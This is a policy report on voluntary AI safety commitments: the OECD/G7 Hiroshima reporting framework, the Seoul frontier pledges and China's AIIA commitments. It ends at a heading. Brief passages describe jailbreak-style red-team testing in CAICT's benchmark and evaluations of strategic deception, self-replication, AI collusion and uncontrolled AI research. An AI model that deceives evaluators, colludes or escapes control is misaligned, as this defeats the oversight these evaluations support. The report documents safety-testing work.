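Most answers are free text of any length. For instance, one question asks how the organisation tests whether a system is fit to leave development, and gives red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses) as an example.

Under the first version of the rules, which the OECD published with the questionnaire, an organisation could report only if its home country belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, a related group of governments, or had adhered to the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so a company based there probably could not have reported.

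OECD staff checked that the organisation came from an eligible country, had answered every question and had provided working links. They did not check whether the answers were true. The OECD could ask for further evidence in private, and it could remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report, but somebody else would probably have had to discover the problem first.

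By 30 November 2026 the OECD's public list contained 60 reports from 44 organisations in eleven countries. None was Chinese.

| Country | Reports published in 2025 | Reports published in 2026, to 30 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark, Israel and Luxembourg | 2 | 1 |
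| Total | 25 | 35 |

Japan started the process and supplied the most reports in the first year. France supplied none that year and ten in 2026, when it held the G7 presidency. This suggests that encouragement from a host government matters a good deal. Britain and Italy, both G7 members, have supplied none.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both 2025 and 2026, and Google reported in 2025 and probably again in 2026. Meta and xAI have not reported. The first rules required a new report at least every twelve months, but nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without filing another.

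### What a report looks like

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, filed its first report in April 2025. The opening question is how the organisation defines and classifies different types of AI risk. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers it with one sentence directing readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. A later question on security has five parts, including how often the company reviews its security measures and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. Anthropic answered all five with a single sentence pointing to the hub.

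A few answers give information directly. Anthropic wrote that all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards, and that new employees learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework. It also mentioned an agreement to share information about threats with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Most of the report, though, refers readers to material that Anthropic keeps elsewhere and can change at any time.

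OpenAI filed on the same day and answered at much greater length. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states, in answer to the first question, that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before the company develops it further. OpenAI also wrote that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had tested its GPT-4o model before launch. These answers are more informative than a link, but the OECD had not checked any of them.

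Anthropic's report is 10 pages long, OpenAI's is 30 and Microsoft's is 60, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. Length is a poor guide to how careful a company is, because the hub that Anthropic cites may well hold more detail than another firm's full answers. But length does affect whether anyone can compare the companies, and enabling comparison was one of the framework's stated purposes.

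### What the reports have shown so far

The OECD published an analysis of the first 20 reports in September 2025. OECD (2025) found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole, but that only some large firms had made much progress with watermarks and similar tools. *G7 AI transparency reporting* adds in its summary that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Organisations commonly worked with governments and academics but less with civil society. Several organisations also found that writing the report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

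These findings are based on what companies wrote about themselves. The last one is perhaps the most believable, since a company has little to gain by inventing it. It also suggests that reporting can be useful even without outside checking, because a firm that has to explain who is responsible for an incident may discover that it has not made anyone responsible.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers too general to verify. Companies often did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned or were piloting, and they described safety tests without giving error rates or scores. Thirteen organisations wrote about the whole company, ten combined this with details of particular models and one focused on its models, so even careful readers would struggle to compare the reports. The questionnaire was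 partly to blame, because many of its questions take the form "Does your organization do X?" and can be answered with little more than a yes.

The survey is weaker evidence than the criticism of the reports themselves, because the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. The researchers want to keep the scheme and improve it. Brookings, the think tank that published the study, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all filed reports.

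University of Tokyo researchers proposed scoring the reports. According to the OECD's summary, participating companies objected that a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage firms from taking part. They have a point, because a company that admits a weakness might score below one that hides it. But a company with good practices gains little from reporting if readers cannot tell it apart from its competitors. Bogen and colleagues suggest a milder step, in which each company would state whether an outsider has audited any part of its report, who did so and what they found.

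### The May 2026 update

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. The new questionnaire is more structured, with less free text. It separates companies that develop models from those that build applications on them or use them, so that each can focus on the relevant questions. It also covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. OECD (2026) presented the changes mainly as a way to bring in small and medium-sized firms.

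This deals with some of the complaints about comparability but not with verification. The OECD says in its current terms that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publication, and that companies alone are responsible for the reports' accuracy.

More than 50 organisations promised to report under the new version, according to the OECD's launch announcement. By the end of November, about 20 of them had a 2026 report listed. Mistral, France's best-known model developer, had promised a report but not filed one. Those that filed include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and a South Korean preparatory school that had also reported in 2025. The G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced AI systems, but most of the growth in reporting has come from other kinds of organisation. Their reports may still be useful to others that use AI.

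### The Friends Group

The G7 has also looked for support from other governments. According to Bogen and colleagues, its Hiroshima Process Friends Group had grown to 57 countries and one region by January 2026. The members support the aim of safe, secure and trustworthy AI and encourage organisations to use the code and the reporting framework. Joining does not oblige a government to pass a law or make its companies report. A separate Partners' Community of 27 companies and international organisations helps the governments and encourages developers to report.

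Membership in the Friends Group did not make a country's companies eligible to report. Bogen and colleagues identified 13 member countries whose organisations were ineligible under the OECD's rules, including Indonesia, Laos, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Laos and Vietnam are also WAICO signatories. Three of the 13, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, may qualify through the EU. The G7 had asked these governments to support the code while excluding their companies from reporting, the main activity connected with it. By the end of November 2026, the OECD's list included no reports from organisations in any of the 13.

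### Company leaders at Évian

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, less than three weeks after the OECD launched version 2.0. They adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online that covers chatbots. Tanner and colleagues note that none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process. The scheme continued, and the OECD kept publishing reports. But a voluntary scheme relies on governments to give companies some reason to take part, and the governments that created this one missed an easy chance to do so.

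The company executives France had invited to lunch with the leaders had a different proposal. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", meaning they should not each make different rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI told governments not to leave their responsibilities to companies like OpenAI.

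Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that the offer is self-serving, since companies save money when they face one set of rules, but still worth accepting.

An American-led body of democracies would exclude China by design. Amodei also wanted trade in chips and critical components to exclude China, according to Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic, DeepMind, and the G7*, which relays a CNBC report of the closed-door lunch. The executives' plan would give companies a larger role than the Hiroshima code does but cover fewer countries than the UN forums China prefers.

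Wheeler asks that civil society and governments join the companies in writing the standards, that governments oversee the work, and that the result be enforceable. Wheeler also wants the standards to cover how companies behave, including whether they give competitors fair access to models and computing power. Companies would probably prefer purely technical standards, which in Wheeler's view would let governments appear to act without holding anyone to account.

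Wheeler's precedents come from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted, which makes it harder to do business with foreign banks. National regulators enforce the capital rules of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. (Wheeler dates this committee to the 2008 financial crisis, but central bankers founded it in 1974.) In both cases, governments or their regulators can penalize those who do not comply. An AI standard would need similar enforcement powers in each country, but the United States, where most of the companies at the lunch are based, had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models two weeks earlier.

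## The Seoul commitments and the company pledges that followed

Several of the companies at the Évian lunch had been making promises to governments for three years. On 21 July 2023 President Biden met seven American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) at the White House and announced that they had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Much of what companies later signed in Seoul came from these commitments.

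### The White House pledges of 2023

The talks began in May 2023, when Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies then asked for a second meeting about cybersecurity, according to the White House fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Officials drew up the terms in consultation with technology executives, according to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, and the companies may already have been following most of them. The administration also consulted twenty other governments, including Brazil, India and Kenya but not China. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders that July to discuss the risks of AI, but the fact sheet does not mention them having any role in the commitments.

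The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks. They agreed to protect their model weights, reward outsiders who found vulnerabilities, and develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to publish what their systems could and could not do, to study the risks to society, and to build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

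Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that these promises did not explain how testing would affect the decision to release a model. A company could discover that its model helped people make biological weapons, release it anyway, and still have kept its promise to test.

The first version also applied only to models more powerful than those already released, such as GPT-4, so it covered nothing on the market at the time. Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them were likely to overtake the leaders, so under the July wording they might never have had to do anything. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) therefore applied instead to any generative model more powerful than the same company's previous best. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

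Nobody had the job of checking. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) found no benchmarks in the text, and the White House could not give a date for any reporting or outside review. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said the government would use "every lever" to enforce the commitments but also needed legislation, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation covered the same issues, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

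### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul text opens by repeating all eight White House subjects in the same order. The new material is in eight numbered paragraphs, which connect test results to decisions about whether to go ahead with a model.

Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They take into account what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".

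Under Paragraph II, each company sets thresholds in advance at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless reduced, and then monitors how close its models are to them. It explains how it chose the thresholds and gives specific examples of situations that would cross them. The thresholds should also fit any relevant international agreements that the company's home government has joined.

In paragraph III, companies promise to explain which safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds. Paragraph IV sets limits that had no counterpart in the White House pledges. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is below that threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, it must not develop or deploy the model.

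In the remaining paragraphs, companies promise to invest in better methods (V) and to give the people responsible named roles and enough resources (VI). They also promise to publish how they are carrying out the commitments (VII), except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted outsiders, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Finally, they agree to explain what role, if any, outsiders play in assessing their risks and compliance (VIII).

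The commitments define a "frontier" model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so a signatory well behind the leaders could argue that the paragraphs apply to none of its models. The opening also allows companies to change their approach to any of the eight paragraphs as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons.

### How a threshold works in practice

The basic idea is a promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy, called these promises "if-then commitments". According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Karnofsky argued that people can agree on such commitments even if they disagree about whether the danger is close.

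Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. It requires stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that reach a threshold for helping to engineer chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution before releasing the model. These protections secured the model's weights more tightly and made it harder for users to bypass its safeguards.

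So a company can still release a model that reaches a threshold, provided it meets the conditions that then apply. In this example, Anthropic handled doubt sensibly by acting without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. But Anthropic itself set the threshold, interpreted the tests and decided that the protections were good enough.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of these decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds for these weapons and had described itself as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Anthropic shares its list of the capabilities that worry it only with selected organisations, and it has good reason to, because a public list could help the wrong people. But the Seoul text states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed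 a threshold, and readers of Anthropic's policy cannot do this without the list.

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a survey of experts, recommended thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. It also raised a conflict of interest, since a company may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below its own threshold. An early commentary, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, called the Seoul text close to the best promise one could hope for, short of every company adopting the same specific policy. But its author thought that a company could publish a basically meaningless framework without people noticing. The author also regretted that the text did not mention internal deployment, in which a company uses an unreleased model itself, for example to develop more AI.

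The promise to hold back is the most demanding part of the arrangement and perhaps the least secure. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic, citing collective action problems, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. A developer that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. The Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach if they explain themselves, so it is hard to say whether this change broke the May 2024 commitment.

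### Who held the pen

Companies had been involved in the summits from the start. In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Sunak announced one the following month. Shortly before the summit, he said that only developers were testing the most advanced models and that the world should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

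The Seoul text reflects both positions. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already proposed the main mechanism, recommending that developers set risk thresholds in advance and commit to specific safeguards at each. Companies supplied working models, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* traces the commitments to the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Britain and South Korea then persuaded a larger group of companies to sign, so the pledge was formally the companies' own but owed a good deal to the two governments.

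At least one non-profit, the evaluator METR, indirectly influenced the Seoul text through a company's policy. It worked with Anthropic to develop the first of these frameworks, published in September 2023, and later counted how many signatories had published theirs.

Otherwise, outside experts appear in the record mainly as commentators. The hosts' announcement includes reactions to the finished document from academics, think tanks and safety organisations. None describes helping to draft it, and the announcement quotes no trade union or consumer group. Some endorsements came with conditions. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the voluntary ones. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, wanted thresholds that work across companies and countries,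 whereas the text lets each company choose its own.

There was already some reason to doubt that voluntary promises would be enough. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether such commitments were sufficient, and its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* quotes the ministry's answer that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

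The summit produced a second, more general company pledge. Fourteen companies promised to work with governments and each other on AI safety, including international standards, according to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*. Six of the fourteen had not signed the commitments on thresholds.

### The signatories and the Chinese companies

Sixteen organisations signed in May 2024. The UK government updated the list on 7 February 2025, and it has since contained twenty.

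| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Added by February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.ai |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | – |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | – |
| Canada | Cohere | – |
| France | Mistral AI | – |

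Zhipu could sign without its government because the hosts dealt with companies directly and did not require a company's home country to join the leaders' declaration. The two organisations from the United Arab Emirates also signed without their government being part of that declaration, although the UAE, unlike China, joined the ministers' statement the next day.

The hosts had supporters in Chinese AI research. Besides Yi Zeng, their announcement quotes Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University, and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. Contacts like these may have helped bring in Zhipu, but the announcement contains no proof of this. It also does not identify who approached the company or mention whether Zhipu asked for permission in Beijing.

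Chinese officials probably did not object. Before a company offers the public in China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must register its model with regulators and pass a security assessment. A start-up that depends on this approval would be unlikely to sign a foreign document it expected the regulators to resent. The risk was even lower by the time MiniMax and 01.ai joined, because seventeen Chinese companies had signed similar promises at home two months earlier.

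The arrangement had advantages for China's government. A Chinese company could join a Western-led process and gain some credibility abroad, while the state accepted no obligation and could keep insisting that governments should make the rules. China had endorsed the Bletchley declaration and would sign the one in Paris, so its absence from the governments' texts in Seoul was not a boycott of the summits. Chinese companies' signatures are therefore good evidence that Beijing tolerates company pledges made abroad, but much weaker evidence that it accepts a multistakeholder model, because the pledges gave neither the companies nor anyone else authority over policy.

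The split also left a gap in the commitments. They define a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered, so Zhipu is supposed to seek advice on its thresholds from the Chinese government, which agreed to nothing in Seoul. The ministers who agreed there to develop shared risk thresholds planned to involve companies, civil society and academics, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. If they had turned the shared thresholds into an international agreement, paragraph II would have required American companies, but not Chinese companies, to align their thresholds with it. A Chinese company could not close this gap by signing the commitments, because only its government could join such an agreement.

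The commitments also have limited reach in China. All three Chinese signatories were start-ups, and none had published a safety framework by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek signed the Chinese industry's text but not the Seoul one.

### Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Governments had also hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds by then, but the declaration they adopted in Paris contained none. China signed the declaration, but the United States refused, as did Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit nine months earlier.

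On 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026) describes as "a shared voluntary framework". The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven participants. Seven (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had also signed in Seoul. The other four, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, are Indian.

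In New Delhi, the companies promised to improve how they measure the use of AI in the real economy and how they evaluate AI systems in different languages and cultural settings. Neither promise involves a threshold or a point at which a company must hold back a model, whereas in Seoul the companies had promised to give up a product in an extreme case. The New Delhi promises fit the companies' commercial interests much better, since they involve collecting better information and making products work for more people.

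The change of subject makes sense for India, which has many languages and few developers near the frontier. It has more to gain from systems that work in Hindi or Tamil, and from data on how AI affects jobs, than from another pledge about models built in California. Britain had likewise wanted to lead on safety and had obtained a safety pledge. In this kind of multistakeholder process, companies write or approve the pledges, but the host government has a large say in their subject.

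The two subjects overlap. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the New Delhi commitments while addressing weapons and hacking, which are central to the Seoul frameworks. The Forum reports emerging evidence that safeguards can work less well outside English, so a company that tests its thresholds only in English could miss a danger that a user would find in another language. Because it is unclear whether the weakness lies in the models, in the separate filters that screen requests and answers, or in both, the Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

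No Chinese company appears on The Asia Group's list or in TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*, which names most of the same participants. NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* notes that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year, which may have played a part. Relations between India and China were improving but still contentious. During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as an effort to counter Chinese AI. That would have made it awkward for a Chinese company to sign in New Delhi, whether or not the Indian government had invited one.

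## China's domestic industry commitments

Most of China's leading AI developers have made their safety promises at home. In December 2024, seventeen of them signed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and the commitments cover both, including testing new models and encrypting customers' data.

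### The alliance and its links to the state

The AIIA dates from 2017 and counts many of China's top technology firms and universities among its members, according to New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) guides it, as Singer explains. The ministry also oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute that contributes to international standards, including at the ITU. CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general, according to the announcement of CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a later version of the pledge. (CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of Chinese research institutions.)

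In its *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026), CAICT writes that it researched, drafted and released the commitments through the AIIA. It does not mention negotiating with the companies, so it is hard to know how much they shaped the text. The AIIA had been more open with an earlier pledge on self-discipline, publishing a draft on 31 May 2019 and taking comments from members and the public until the end of June.

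The Seoul commitments were the obvious model for China's domestic ones. According to Singer, their creators had approached Chinese companies before the May 2024 summit, although only Zhipu signed there. In Singer's view, Chinese institutions often launch a domestic version of an idea before China accepts the international one, because an idea with Chinese roots is easier to defend politically. The government did this in 2023, when it published its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before endorsing the Bletchley declaration. MiniMax and 01.ai likewise signed the domestic commitments before joining the Seoul ones.

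The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the first signatories by their registered names. Under their better-known names, they were:

- the internet and cloud companies Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which belongs to ByteDance
- the model start-ups 01.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu
- the older AI firms Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
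- Huawei, the security company 360, and two state-owned telecoms groups, China Mobile and China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary)

Moonshot and StepFun, which also develop large models, were not among them. By January 2026 CAICT counted 22 signatories.

### What the six commitments ask for

Under Commitment I, each company is to name a leader for AI safety, set up a specialist team and manage risks from development through to deployment. It should also take "appropriate" measures when it releases a model openly, and define "realistic safety risk baselines". A baseline could in principle work like a Seoul threshold, but the text does not specify what a baseline should measure or what a company must do if a model fails to meet it.

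Under Commitment II, experts red-team each model before its release or update. For large models, they focus on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. In most of these fields, an unreliable answer could harm a customer or a patient. Unlike American companies' frontier safety frameworks, the commitment does not mention weapons or hacking.

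In Commitments III and IV, which cover security, companies promise to look for data poisoning (tampering with training data so that a model learns something false or harmful), encrypt operational data and stop models from revealing private information. They also promise to simulate attacks on their own systems and to decide in advance who is responsible when something goes wrong. Singer finds these requirements more comprehensive than Seoul's. However, neither commitment mentions protecting model weights, which the Seoul signatories promised to do. The omission makes sense for a company that publishes its weights, as DeepSeek does, but less sense for one that keeps its best model private.

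Under Commitment V, which covers transparency, companies should disclose how they manage safety, describe what their models can and cannot do, and warn the public of risks through model documentation or service agreements. In Commitment VI, they promise to study newer risks, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and to share their findings.

| Chinese commitment | Sets a threshold? | Promises to halt? | Requires publication? | Nearest promise in Seoul |
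| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I. Safety teams and risk management | Only undefined "baselines" | No | No | Thresholds for severe risks, a halt if safeguards cannot keep a model below them, and named roles |
| II. Model testing | No | No | No | Risk assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate", during training |
| III. Data security | No | No | No | None that is close |
| IV. Infrastructure security | No | No | No | Protection of model weights |
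| V. Transparency | No | No | Yes, of safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks | The same, plus a safety framework and an account of any outside checks |
| VI. Frontier research | No | No | Yes, of research findings | Research into risks and investment in better methods |

Most of what the two texts share comes from the opening of the Seoul text. The Seoul promises on thresholds and halting have no real counterpart in the Chinese text. CAICT's report also omits these promises, summarising the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release.

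Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show support for AI after its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies. This is plausible, but the companies may also have preferred not to promise a halt. Without a record of the drafting, outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

### The 2025 revision and newer pacts

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT presented a revised text of the commitments with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions in the CnAISDA network. The sixth commitment now asks companies to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields" more thoroughly, which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. A seventh commitment covers international cooperation and public education about AI.

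The revision also dropped the sentence about bias and uncontrollable elements in agents and robots. The new text is therefore somewhat closer to Western frameworks on misuse, but further from them on loss of control. It still contains no threshold and no promise to halt.

Accounts differ on who signed this version. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek and some other important companies were absent from the second round. A reader commented on the article that companies had not yet signed anything new, because the text was a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments. Zhang and colleagues report that five more companies signed the update.

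CAICT's figures support the reader's account. In its report, CAICT counts all 22 signatories (the original seventeen plus five) under the December 2024 text and treats the revision as a separate document. The revision's preamble also names the network's members, not the companies, as the parties launching it. DeepSeek's absence from the second text is therefore weak evidence that the company had lost interest.

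Other pledges have followed on narrower subjects. At the same conference, CAICT joined Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and a UN agency in issuing an initiative on the safety of open-source models, according to *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (City News Service, 2025). *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (TechNode, 2026) reported that an internet industry association released a pact with Baidu and other companies in July 2026, covering personal data and AI agents.

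On 4 November 2026, CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, released the newest pact, a convention on AI agents, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures. Some concern security and users' rights, while others would make different companies' agents work together and speed up the use of agents in manufacturing, so the convention is partly an industrial policy.

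### What the companies disclosed and what CAICT tested

In July 2025, seven months after the first signing, 18 companies reported on what they had done under the commitments. They gave 43 examples, according to CAICT's report, and the AIIA published these on a website, grouped by the six commitments. The examples include safety team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans.

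CAICT calls these examples typical practices, but companies had a reason to choose ones that reflected well on them. Companies reporting under the Hiroshima code answer a fixed set of questions from the OECD, which makes gaps easier to spot. CAICT has one advantage over the OECD, since it already tests Chinese models. Its report proposes, as future work, using tests to check whether the disclosures are true.

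The main tests are part of CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, which it began in April 2024 with the AIIA and more than 30 organisations. The benchmark contains over a million test items and uses more than 20 attack methods, such as prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. To test models that write code, CAICT took fragments from real open-source projects, built risky tasks around them and disguised the tasks the way an attacker might. This produced more than 15,000 prompts in nine programming languages.

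CAICT released results for 15 models in July 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to the newsletter ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of the published results do not identify the model. In another test, CAICT found that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack, but customers could not find out which model it was.

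CAICT invited companies to register for a new round in 2026, with testing in June and July and certificates afterwards. A company can show a good certificate to its customers, so it has a commercial reason to take part. Companies publish few safety test results themselves. China Economic Review (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that the research firm SemiAnalysis found results for only 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers.

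The benchmark also uses "red line" differently from Western safety frameworks. In CAICT's report, the phrase appears alongside content safety and legal compliance, so a model can cross a red line by producing forbidden content. A Shanghai laboratory has done more work on the separate problem of models that help people build weapons.

### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

Concordia AI and the state-backed non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It contains the thresholds that the AIIA commitments lack. Its basic idea comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper named after the principle that safety should improve at the same rate as capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph.

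The framework uses two thresholds for each risk. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous level, and a red line marks a risk that is unacceptable. Together they create three zones:

- In the green zone, below the yellow line, a model needs only basic testing.
- In the yellow zone, the developer adds stronger safeguards and oversight before going further.
- In the red zone, the framework can restrict further development or public release.

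One red line in biology is crossed when a model makes harmful agents easier to obtain and spread. Developers check for this with sets of test questions such as WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory research. They should also forecast a model's abilities before training and continue to monitor it after release. Test scores are weak evidence of real danger because a model can answer questions about a pathogen without being much help to someone trying to grow it.

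The laboratory then applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Every model was in the green or yellow zone, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

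Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are reassuring only about those from mid-2025. A February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, re-examined five of the areas and added 17 more difficult scenarios for cyberattacks.

Elmgren and colleagues called the laboratory's work a significant step forward for China, where evaluators had done little work on strategic deception or weapons. The laboratory used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese and Western researchers can run similar tests while their governments disagree about who should make the rules for AI.

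The framework is voluntary, and its main user appears to be the laboratory that helped write it. Zhipu, now also called Z.AI, has come closest to joining in. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has eight contributors, three from Zhipu and five from Concordia AI, and deals with models that anyone can download. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, so it must make any decision to withhold the model before release. Zhipu had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Helping to write a general one is progress, but does not by itself commit the company to applying it to its own models.

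Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) recommend setting capability thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. They also want developers to keep the option of shutting a system down, and they call for ways to check whether companies keep their safety commitments. Their report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, was written for the World Internet Conference, a forum that China's government helped create. Experts from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed, although the report does not represent any institution's position. People close to the AIIA pledge are therefore discussing what it lacks, but the report's recommendations do not commit their employers.

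### Duties that companies cannot decline

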